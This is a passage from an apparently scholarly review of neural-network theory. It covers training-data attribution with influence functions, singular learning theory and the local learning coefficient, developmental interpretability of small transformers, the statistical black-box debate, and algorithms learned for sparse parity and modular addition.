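(1/N) Σₙ ½(f(xₙ; w) − f(xₙ; w_s))² − (1/N)L_m + (λ/2)|w − w_s|².

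This raises the loss on the removed example while keeping the weights and the other predictions close to their original values. Using a tenth of the MNIST digits, Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with this target and with two kinds of retraining. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal target |
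|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Only 20 examples were deleted per network, so many of the retraining correlations are consistent with zero. The difference from the last column is still clear.

The reply gives engineers a precise target for testing approximations, and Bae and colleagues showed that this proximal target can help find mislabelled examples. But it does not establish that a network would have behaved differently without a certain document. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximations against the proximal target but left open how well it reflects real training, and they expected it to miss large changes such as the formation of complex circuits. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions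 Do* (2023) similarly found that influence functions can predict the effects of a limited period of fine-tuning but become less accurate as training continues.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

Random starting weights are a further obstacle, because no method can predict from the data alone how one run will differ from another. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) divides the prediction error into an avoidable part and the variance between runs. It removes the variance by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so the question becomes how different training data would have changed that particular network.

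Applying the chain rule backwards through every training step gives the influence function exactly, without assuming that training reached a minimum. However, the training procedure must respond smoothly to changes in the data, and many standard procedures need modification first. To test the method, researchers removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained. For a ResNet-9 image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. Part of this advantage arises because the new method predicts the results of a single training run, whereas the older methods estimate an average over runs.

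Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoided inverting the curvature matrix. They sample many sets of weights near the trained ones, using gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The influence of case m on q is then

−Cov(L_m(w), q(w)),

where the covariance is over the sampled weights. If settings that fit case m well also tend to give a high q, then putting more weight on that case would raise q. For the four numbers above, with a flat prior and a noise variance of 1, the posterior for the mean is normal with mean 4 and variance ¼. The covariance between ½(10 − w)² and w is −6 × ¼ = −1.5, so the influence is 1.5, as in the classical formula. Kreer and colleagues note that the method is related to susceptibilities, which measure how a model's components respond to changes in the data.

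In retraining experiments on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method was about as accurate as EK-FAC but took around five times as long. It was less accurate on a language model with 14 million parameters, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest models they timed, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but they lacked the compute to run retraining experiments at that size, so its accuracy on large language models is unknown.

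### Tests with known sources

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether attribution methods find the right training examples when the source of a behaviour is known. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then examined the ten most influential sentences for behaviours that only the model trained with those sentences had learned.

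At best, 86% of those sentences contained the target pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Many of the others were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". When the target was a fact, at most 35% of the sentences mentioned both parts of it, such as a country and its capital, and most of the influential sentences in the Wikipedia experiment mentioned only one.

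That could be because the method failed or because models learn facts from scattered evidence. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the facts by less than four percentage points, which suggests that scattered evidence is at least part of the explanation.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on invented facts, which a model could learn only from the documents that stated them. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on functions that each return a fixed value. With one document per fact, EK-FAC found the correct document 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of its 50 highest-ranked documents were correct. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Simple word matching did well throughout because the invented function names were distinctive.

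When 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may barely change the output, so its influence is small even if the model learned the fact only from those 50. A good method should still rank them above unrelated documents. Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to do so to the loss function. If a model gives the correct token probability p, the gradient of cross-entropy is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, an alternative loss. At p = 0.99, it is 100 times smaller. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore add little to a document's score, for the same reason that influence vanishes when a network fits its data exactly. Using the alternative loss and scoring each document by its most influential tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

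Accuracy in these tests may not carry over to other uses. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of changing a language model's training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method can give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

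### Sources and computation

Attribution can help explain why a model produced an output. If one document has nearly all the influence, the model may have memorised it, whereas influence spread over thousands of loosely related documents suggests that it learned a more general pattern. Attribution can also identify a mislabelled or malicious example that an engineer should remove.

A list of influential training examples does not describe the computation that produces an output. One model might retrieve the capital of Poland in a single layer and another might assemble the answer over several, yet the same training sentences could be influential in both. Grosse and colleagues divided influence between layers and found that the middle layers had the most abstract connections between training examples and outputs. Dividing influence this way helps locate the weights through which an example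 had its effect, but does not show what those weights compute.

In an infinitely wide network, exact smoother weights give the contribution of every training output to a prediction, but they don't explain how the network computes it. The weights depend on the kernel, which is a dot product of gradients that involve all the hidden units. To explain why the network treats two inputs as similar, we would still have to explain what those units do. Conversely, a full description of the computation would not identify the training data, because different data sets can produce the same fit, just as the samples 1, 2, 3, 10 and 4, 4, 4, 4 have the same mean.

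## Complexity when many weight settings give the same function

White's limit law fails for a network with a redundant hidden unit, because the loss is then constant along a connected line or surface of best weights. The effective number of parameters can also be misleading for such a network, because it is based on approximating the loss as a quadratic bowl. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which dates from about 2001, instead measures complexity by the volume of weight settings nearly as good as the best.

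### A model with two weights

The simplest example has one input, one linear hidden unit and no constants:

f(x) = abx.

Suppose that the true function is zero, so y is only noise, with variance 1, and that x² averages 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by

K(a, b) = ½a²b².

The loss is zero if either weight is zero, so the best weights form two lines that cross at the origin. If a = 0, the hidden unit always outputs zero, so b can take any value without changing the function. If b = 0, the hidden unit doesn't affect the output, so a can take any value. At the origin the curvature is zero in every direction, but the loss rises very slowly if both weights move away from zero. At a = b = 0.1, it has risen by only 0.00005.

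The data determine only the product ab. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.03. If the estimate is 0.03, the training loss is lowest all along the curve ab = 0.03, which includes (0.1, 0.3) and (3, 0.01). The estimate of the product is approximately normally distributed, but a has no single best value and therefore no standard error.

Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings for which K is less than ε. Watanabe proved that, for small ε and under fairly general conditions,

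V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. (This λ is unrelated to the curvatures λᵢ in the effective number of parameters.) A model is regular if different weights always give different functions and the loss has positive curvature in every direction. The low-loss region of a regular model with d weights is an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). A regular model therefore has λ = d/2 and m = 1.

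For example, f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, has an excess loss of ½(a² + b²). Its low-loss region is a disc of area 2πε, so λ = 1. For abx, let both weights lie between −1 and 1. The low-loss region is then a cross-shaped area where |ab| is less than s = √(2ε), and its area is

4s(1 + ln(1/s)).

Since s is proportional to ε^½, λ = ½. The two lines cross, which produces the logarithm and makes m = 2. When ε = 0.00005, the region covers 5.6% of the square for abx and 0.008% for the regular model.

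*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general method for calculating λ. One changes coordinates until the excess loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂)…, and the change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)…. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that share this value. The excess loss of the model abx already has this form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so both give ½. An excess loss of w₁²w₂⁴ gives ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼. Finding suitable coordinates for a real network is very hard, and mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few types of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer, which match the known values for networks with a single input.

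### Free energy

The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the evidence, the quantity that MacKay used to compare networks. If L_N(w*) is the average training loss at the best weights, then in large samples

F ≈ N L_N(w*) + λ ln N − (m − 1) ln ln N.

The first term measures fit, and the other two are the penalty for complexity. With N = 1,000, ln N is 6.91 and ln ln N is 1.93. The penalty for abx is ½ × 6.91 − 1.93 ≈ 1.5, compared with 6.9 for the regular model with two weights. The formula omits a term that stays bounded as N grows. Direct calculation, with a uniform prior over the square and every output equal to zero, gives penalties of about 1.8 and 6.5.

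For a regular model the penalty is (d/2) ln N, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. For a large network, λ may be far below d/2, in which case this criterion penalises its weights too heavily. Watanabe also showed that if the model contains the true distribution, the expected loss of a Bayesian prediction exceeds the minimum by about λ/N. When N = 1,000, this excess is 0.0005 for abx and 0.001 for the regular model.

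The same formula applies to separate regions of weight space. Suppose that one region has λ = 5, and another has λ = 10 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. With 1,000 cases, the second region's better fit lowers its free energy by 10 relative to the first, but its larger λ raises it by 5 × ln 1,000 ≈ 34.5, so the posterior favours the first. Above about 4,200 cases, the posterior favours the second, more complex region. Transitions like this led researchers to look for similar stages in the training of networks.

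### Estimating the coefficient near trained weights

The learning coefficient describes a whole model. To describe one trained network, Lau and colleagues measure volume only in a small ball around its weights w*, which gives the local learning coefficient. They estimate it by sampling:

1. Start at w*, assuming that it is a local minimum of the loss.
2. Define a probability distribution over nearby weights, proportional to exp(−Nβ L_N(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²). Setting β = 1/ln N spreads the distribution out, and γ determines how strongly it pulls the weights back towards w*.
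3. Draw samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights down the gradient for a random batch of data and back towards w*, then adds normal noise.
4. Discard the early steps, before the loss levels off.
5. Average the loss over the remaining samples, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by Nβ.

A single weight along which the loss has curvature c shows why this works, if we ignore γ. The samples have variance 1/(Nβc), so the loss rises by an average of ½c × 1/(Nβc) = 1/(2Nβ). Multiplying by Nβ gives ½, whatever the curvature. A flat direction contributes nothing, and a direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance from the minimum contributes ¼.

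With γ included, a curved direction contributes

½ × Nβc/(Nβc + γ).

For a quadratic loss, the total is therefore half the effective number of parameters, with γ acting as weight decay. When N = 1,000, Nβ is about 145, and a direction with a curvature of 0.01 contributes 0.30 if γ = 1 but 0.06 if γ = 10. The true coefficient does not depend on γ or on any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The rectified linear unit that earlier counted as 0.67 or 0.99 of a parameter, depending on the relative sizes of its two weights, has λ = ½ in both cases.

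The estimate also depends on the sampler, and Lau and colleagues found that the sampler's step size matters most. If the step size is too small, the samples stay too close to w* and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the calculation becomes unstable. The estimate can be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived an exact formula for the coefficient. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even where training loss was near zero. Nobody knows the true coefficients for ResNet18, so this experiment supports using the estimates to compare similar networks, but it doesn't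 show that the values themselves are accurate.

### Stages in training

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of two small transformers. Transformers are the networks used in current language models, and their attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

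The first transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about three million weights. They divided its training into stages at the points where the estimated coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
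| 900–6,500 | Uses word order and learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. It works with the previous-token heads, so the third and fourth stages build one circuit. At the end of the first stage, the model's cross-entropy was within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible for a model given only the current token.

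The second transformer had about 50,000 weights. Each of its inputs was a list of examples from a new random linear function, and it had to predict the next output. It first learned to predict zero, which is the best prediction that ignores the examples, and then learned to use them. From step 40,000 to step 320,000 the estimated coefficient fell sharply, while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that these zeros explain part of the fall, because they make the output insensitive to many other weights, just as b has no effect on abx when a is zero.

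Similar stages appeared when they repeated the training from other random starts. But they looked for internal changes after finding the boundaries, and a training run contains many changes that could be matched to a boundary. They did not establish that changes in the coefficient cause changes in structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the evidence is still largely retrospective and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

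### Attention heads and the data that shape them

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied individual heads in the same kind of two-layer language model. They let the sampler change only one head's weights to get a coefficient for that head. They could also measure the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code.

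The coefficients of different heads followed similar curves at first and then diverged. An algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the functions that the researchers had separately identified for the heads. In the second layer, heads with simple functions, such as induction, had low coefficients. Those with high coefficients had memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them.

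The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, they ablated each head, replacing its output with an uninformative value. Ablating the head with the higher coefficient on code most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, as expected.

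They also noticed that some first-layer heads seemed to lose information about simple multigrams during the third stage. Further ablations suggested that these heads had begun to pass information to second-layer heads. One second-layer head matched brackets, and by the end of training it depended on the first-layer heads for nested brackets but hardly at all for unnested ones. They used the coefficients to decide where to look for this circuit, then relied on the ablations for evidence of what it did.

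Susceptibilities extend the approach by measuring how a component responds to a small change in the mix of training data. *Structural Inference* (2025), by Garrett Baker and colleagues, applies them to small language models. Suppose we replace a small fraction h of ordinary text with code, and let φ be the rise in ordinary loss when the sampler moves one head's weights. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h:

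−Nβ Cov(φ, code loss − ordinary loss),

where the covariance is over the sampled weights. This is the same kind of calculation as a Bayesian influence function, applied to a component.

Suppose a head has a single weight, and the ordinary loss has curvature 1 while the code loss has curvature 3. Mixing in 1% of code raises the curvature to 1.02. The average of φ, multiplied by Nβ, falls from 0.50 to 0.49, so the susceptibility on this scale is −1. The negative sign means code constrains the head more tightly than ordinary text does. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to connect training data with internal structure, and uses the local learning coefficient to determine which of several equal-loss solutions the posterior favours.

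### Bayesian theory and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems concern the Bayesian posterior, a distribution over all weight settings, whereas gradient descent follows one path to a single setting. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that Bayesian learning is the best understood method for singular models. Lau and colleagues suspect that the coefficient also influences which solutions gradient descent tends to find, but say that its influence is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning.

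There is some evidence of a connection between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues cite work by Zhongtian Chen and others on small autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their inputs. Under both methods, the autoencoders switched suddenly between ways of encoding the inputs, and the estimated coefficient changed at the same time. But the standard Bayesian account describes moves to lower loss and higher complexity, so it does not explain why the coefficient fell during the language model's third stage, which Hoogland and colleagues describe as an open problem. The coefficient can still be useful where the Bayesian explanation fails, because the volume around a trained network is well defined however the network reached its weights.

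The formulas also describe the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that their errors could be very large for networks with many weights and finite data. Even abx approaches its limit slowly, because the crossing lines introduce a logarithm. With perfect sampling from the square, the estimate of λ at the origin would be 0.34 with 1,000 cases and 0.42 with a million.

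The crossing also disappears if the true function is 0.01x instead of zero, because the best weights then lie on the smooth curve ab = 0.01. In theory this makes m equal to 1, but 1,000 cases are too few to distinguish 0.01 from zero.

Joar Skalse's essay *my criticism of singular learning theory* questions whether the theory explains generalisation at all. A low coefficient means that a function is easy for a particular model to represent precisely, which need not make it simple in any other sense. Lau and colleagues give an example that supports this point:

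f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random look-up table. Near w = 0, the squared distance from f₂ grows as w¹⁶, so f₂ has λ = 1/16, while f₁ has λ = ½. This model is biased towards the look-up table.

Lau and colleagues reply that the example is contrived, because the weights of a real network are more like the source code of a program than a dial that selects between two ready-made functions. They accept that low coefficients alone would not explain why networks prefer simple functions. In the discussion below Skalse's essay, a defender of the theory concedes that it explains how a model with too many weights can generalise, but not why neural networks do so on natural data. The defender thinks the theory's present value lies in studying transitions and emerging structure.

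### What the sampler measures in a larger model

Most of the detailed experiments used very small transformers. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, at 154 points in its training. They first used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components for closing nested brackets. They then measured the loss around each of the model's 144 main components, including its attention heads.

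They found that the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When γ was large enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the pull towards w*. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes estimating the local volume directly, which takes fewer samples.

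Ji and colleagues restricted their measurements to weights that preserved the predictions, where the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. Higher-order terms changed the estimate by about 0.03% at a typical setting, so the estimate was essentially half the effective number of parameters. It had no stable value, because the curvatures declined gradually without a gap. Between two of their settings, weighting the loss 100 times as heavily relative to the pull towards w* multiplied the estimate by about 16. This is a serious problem for reading the estimate as the limit in Watanabe's theory, though comparisons at a fixed setting may still be informative.

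At the end of training, a component's estimated coefficient did indicate how much the model depended on it for the bracket task. The rank correlation between the coefficient and the effect of ablating the component was 0.64. It fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit.

The results over time were weaker. Changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, but using the median ablation effect of all components instead gave 0.50, so most of the correlation came from a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with ablation effects for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those within it. Circuit components became more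 important mainly by having larger effects along directions that were already constrained, which does not raise the count.

Another problem is that the eight heads in the first layer were partly redundant, so ablating any one of them did much less damage than ablating all eight. Changes in the sum of their individual curvatures correlated with changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71), but barely with changes in the effect of ablating all eight together (0.03).

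To find out what the circuit computed, Ji and colleagues identified a set of directions that seemed to record which brackets were still open, and removed those directions from the outputs of the relevant components. Accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%. A learning coefficient does not show what a component represents. In the model abx, for example, the settings with ab = 3 and those with ab = −3 both have λ = ½, although one function rises with x and the other falls.

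## What good prediction reveals about internal mechanisms

Researchers have disagreed since the early 1990s about how much a statistical account of a network's predictions leaves unexplained. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "mechanism", which many statisticians use for the process in the world that produced the data, such as the reasons borrowers default, and interpretability researchers use for the computation inside the network. We can learn about borrowers from a model without understanding how it works internally.

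### The dispute over the black box

Bishop, who rejected the "black box" label, thought the key contribution of networks was their adaptive hidden units. In most applications the inputs are correlated, so the data occupy fewer dimensions than there are inputs. Adaptive units can exploit this, and their number needs to grow only with the complexity of the problem.

Geman and colleagues saw hidden units as one nonlinear device among many, with no advantage over, for example, Gaussian kernels. They did not share the hope of many researchers that hidden layers would "abstract the regularities" from the data and so solve problems that defeated other methods. They wanted designers to build in the important generalisations instead. For instance, a machine with a built-in representation of objects that stayed the same from every viewpoint would only have to store a label for each object.

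Bienenstock and Geman repeated the argument in 1994 in *Comment*, a published response to Cheng and Titterington. They wrote that good performance on new cases depends almost entirely on how representative the training set is and whether the problem happens to suit the model. They thought that learning a representation of objects that ignores pose, shape and lighting was nearly impossible with a realistic number of examples. Handwritten numerals were a special case, with few classes, simple shapes and very large training sets. Simple nearest-neighbour methods did about as well on them as networks did.

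The statistician Leo Breiman cared more about accuracy. In his own 1994 comment on the same article, he observed that statisticians ask each other "what's your data model?", while neural network practitioners ask "what's your accuracy?" In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) sided with the practitioners. He divided statisticians into two cultures. The larger assumes that a particular formula with random noise generated the data, and then estimates the formula's parameters. The smaller treats the source of the data as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman recommended finding an accurate predictor first and then trying to understand why it works. He did not think theory had already explained why. *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (Breiman, 1995) had listed, among the open questions, why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit.

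Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to explain the learned computation itself. They propose an algorithm that a trained network's units carry out, then test the proposal by changing the units and observing the output. Their results and Bishop's can both be correct, because they answer different questions. Evidence could more easily refute the claim by Geman and colleagues, who predict that hidden units will not find useful structure that other general methods miss.

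### Accuracy as evidence about the data

Breiman argued that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the process behind the data. One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Predicting that everyone would survive gave an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced this to 17.4%, and a random forest of decision trees reduced it to 12.3%.

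Logistic regression and the random forest ranked different variables as most important. The largest standardised coefficients in the logistic regression were for variables 7 and 11, but when Breiman refitted it with only those two, its error rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. To measure importance in the forest, he shuffled the values of one variable among patients left out of a tree's training data, and recorded how much the error increased. By this measure, variables 12 and 17 were the most important. A forest using either of them alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better.

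The example supports Breiman's view, though the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% amounts to only about eight patients. But variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, so a model that relies on one can be as accurate as a model that relies on the other. A doctor could not tell from their error rate which variable either model uses.

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a regression, and many of the resulting regressions usually fit within 1% of the best one. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

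Two networks can have different weights but compute the same function, since reordering the hidden units changes the weights without changing the output. Ripley (1997), in *Can Statistical Theory Help Us Use Neural Networks Better?*, avoided this problem by plotting the fitted curves. He fitted a network with eight hidden units to 100 noisy points from 25 different starts. The curves differed visibly, so the networks had learned different functions, yet they fitted the data about equally well.

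Combining the predictions of several models can improve accuracy, but the combined model is harder to explain. Ripley trained classifiers on 89 fragments of glass from crime scenes and tested them on 96 others. Averaging the predictions of several networks with six hidden units lowered the error from 33% to 28%. Breiman's forests, which combine many decision trees, showed a larger gain. A single tree misclassified 12.4% of new cases in a dataset of alphabet letters described by 16 variables, while a forest misclassified 3.4%. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

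### Testing the claim about hidden units

Comparisons from the 1990s mostly agree with Geman and colleagues. Ripley (1994), in *Neural Networks and Related Methods for Classification*, treated networks as one of a class of flexible nonlinear regression methods. In his glass experiment, a nearest-neighbour rule had an error of 26%, about the same as the averaged networks. On handwritten postcodes, Breiman reported errors of 5.1% for a network engineers designed for the task, 6.2% for a standard random forest and 4.1% for a support vector machine. The support vector machine's features were products of up to four pixels, which were not specific to the task.

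Yali Amit and Donald Geman got even better results by building in knowledge of handwritten digits. They defined thousands of small geometric features of the digits and combined them in over 1,000 shallow trees. With 100,000 training examples, their error rate was 0.7%, close to the limit of human performance.

In all these tasks, however, someone could choose good features in advance, or the general-purpose ones were adequate. A fairer test of hidden units is a task whose relevant features nobody knows beforehand. Sparse parity is the simplest example. Each input is a list of 50 random bits, written as 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of three of them:

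y = xᵢxⱼxₖ.

The learner does not know which three bits matter, and there are (50 × 49 × 48)/6 = 19,600 possibilities.

Fixed features do badly on this task. The products for different triples are uncorrelated, and each has an average square of 1, so they behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1. Any n fixed functions span at most n dimensions. Each of the 19,600 products has some share of its squared length within those dimensions. These shares add up to at most n, so they average at most n/19,600.

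The same limit applies to a fixed kernel. With N training cases, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the N functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, x_N). These functions depend on the training inputs but not on the outputs. Averaged over the possible triples, the squared error on new cases is therefore at least

1 − N/19,600.

With 1,000 cases this is 0.95, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. A kernel designed to favour certain triples would do better on those and worse on the others. A kernel that treats all the bits alike has the same expected error whichever triple is correct. Barron's lower bound describes this weakness of fixed functions, and here the size of the effect is easy to calculate.

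Twenty-five random training cases almost certainly contain enough information for an exhaustive search to find the right triple. A wrong triple agrees with each case with probability ½, so the expected number of wrong triples that fit all 25 is 19,600/2²⁵, or about 0.0006.

A network needs only three hidden units to represent the solution. Let s be the sum of the three relevant bits, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and let r(a) be a rectified linear unit, equal to a when a is positive and to zero otherwise. Then

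y = −1 + r(s + 3) − 2r(s + 1) + 2r(s − 1).

This gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 at the four values of s, as required. Each unit has a weight of 1 on the relevant bits and 0 on the other 47.

Training has to find those weights, and a small difference in the gradient between relevant and irrelevant bits can help. Suppose a unit starts with equal weights on all 50 bits and is active when their sum is at least 8. If the network's output is still close to zero, the first update to the weight on bit i is proportional to the average of yxᵢ over all cases, counting a case as zero when the unit is inactive. For a relevant bit, yxᵢ is a product of two bits, and the average is about 0.005. For an irrelevant bit, it is a product of four bits, and the average is about −0.0002. The first update to a relevant weight is therefore about 23 times as large in magnitude as the update to an irrelevant one.

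The push is still weak, and the standard error of an average over 10,000 cases, about 0.004, nearly hides it. For triples among d bits, the number of cases needed to detect the push grows roughly as d², whereas the limit for fixed kernels grows as d³. With 50 bits, one unit and one update, constant factors cancel most of this advantage. The calculation shows where the signal comes from, and a real network can collect it over many units and updates.

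### What the separation theorems require

Several theorems establish a gap between networks and fixed kernels, under conditions that differ in how closely they resemble ordinary training. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem with d inputs that a network can learn from a number of cases proportional to d, while its neural tangent kernel needs at least on the order of d² cases. The result for the network assumes that training finds the best weights under weak weight decay. The paper's proof that training can find them covers only infinitely wide networks with noise added to the gradient.

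In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) proved that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer can learn sparse parities that linear methods with fixed features cannot learn efficiently. They chose input distributions in which the relevant bits are correlated with the output, which makes those bits much easier to identify than when inputs are uniformly distributed.

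*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied networks learning the parity of a few relevant bits among many uniformly random ones. The loss stayed near its starting value for a long time and then fell suddenly, although the weights on the relevant bits had been growing steadily throughout. The number of updates needed rose steeply with the number of relevant bits, and was close to the lowest that any method of this kind is thought to achieve. Even a network with hidden units could not in practice learn a parity of 25 bits out of 50.

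These results show that the 1992 claim by Geman and colleagues does not hold in general. Hidden units can discover which inputs matter without a designer building in the answer, and no fixed kernel can match them across all possible answers. But the result depends on the task's structure, in which only a few bits matter, and Geman and colleagues were right that a method with no preferences would have failed.

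Low error on this task also shows that the trained network is sensitive to all three relevant bits, because no predictor that ignores one of them can beat chance. Accuracy determines the function here, but not the algorithm the network uses to compute it. The network could use the zigzag formula above, multiply two of the bits and then multiply the result by the third, or store the answers for all eight combinations.

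### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is a well-studied task that different algorithms can perform with the same accuracy. The sum wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it did so (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

The network places each number on a circle, at an angle wa for the number a, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles using identities such as

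cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This is highest when c is the correct sum. The network adds up the scores from a few circles with different values of w, which makes the correct answer stand out more clearly.

The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new questions correctly, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the circular algorithm separately and found that it was growing well before test accuracy improved. As in the parity experiments, the network was changing steadily inside, but the error rate did not reflect this.

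In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second algorithm, the Pizza, in similar networks. They called the algorithm above the Clock. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, so their midpoint is in the direction 210°. Doubling this gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The midpoint of 0 and 2 is at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. The network therefore has to treat the opposite directions 30° and 210° as the same answer, like two facing slices of a pizza.

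The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, so the signal is weaker for some pairs.

| Pair with sum 2 | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre (Pizza) | Strength of signal (Clock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 30° | 0.87 | 1 |
| 9 and 5 | 210° | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 and 4 | None | 0 | 1 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A network can solve this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one may not be opposite on another.

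Small changes in starting weights and architecture, including the strength of the attention mechanism, determined which algorithm a network learned from the same training data. Some networks ran both algorithms in parallel. Test accuracies could not have distinguished the two algorithms, but the full set of output scores could have, because the Pizza algorithm's scores depend on the difference between the two input numbers as well as on their sum.

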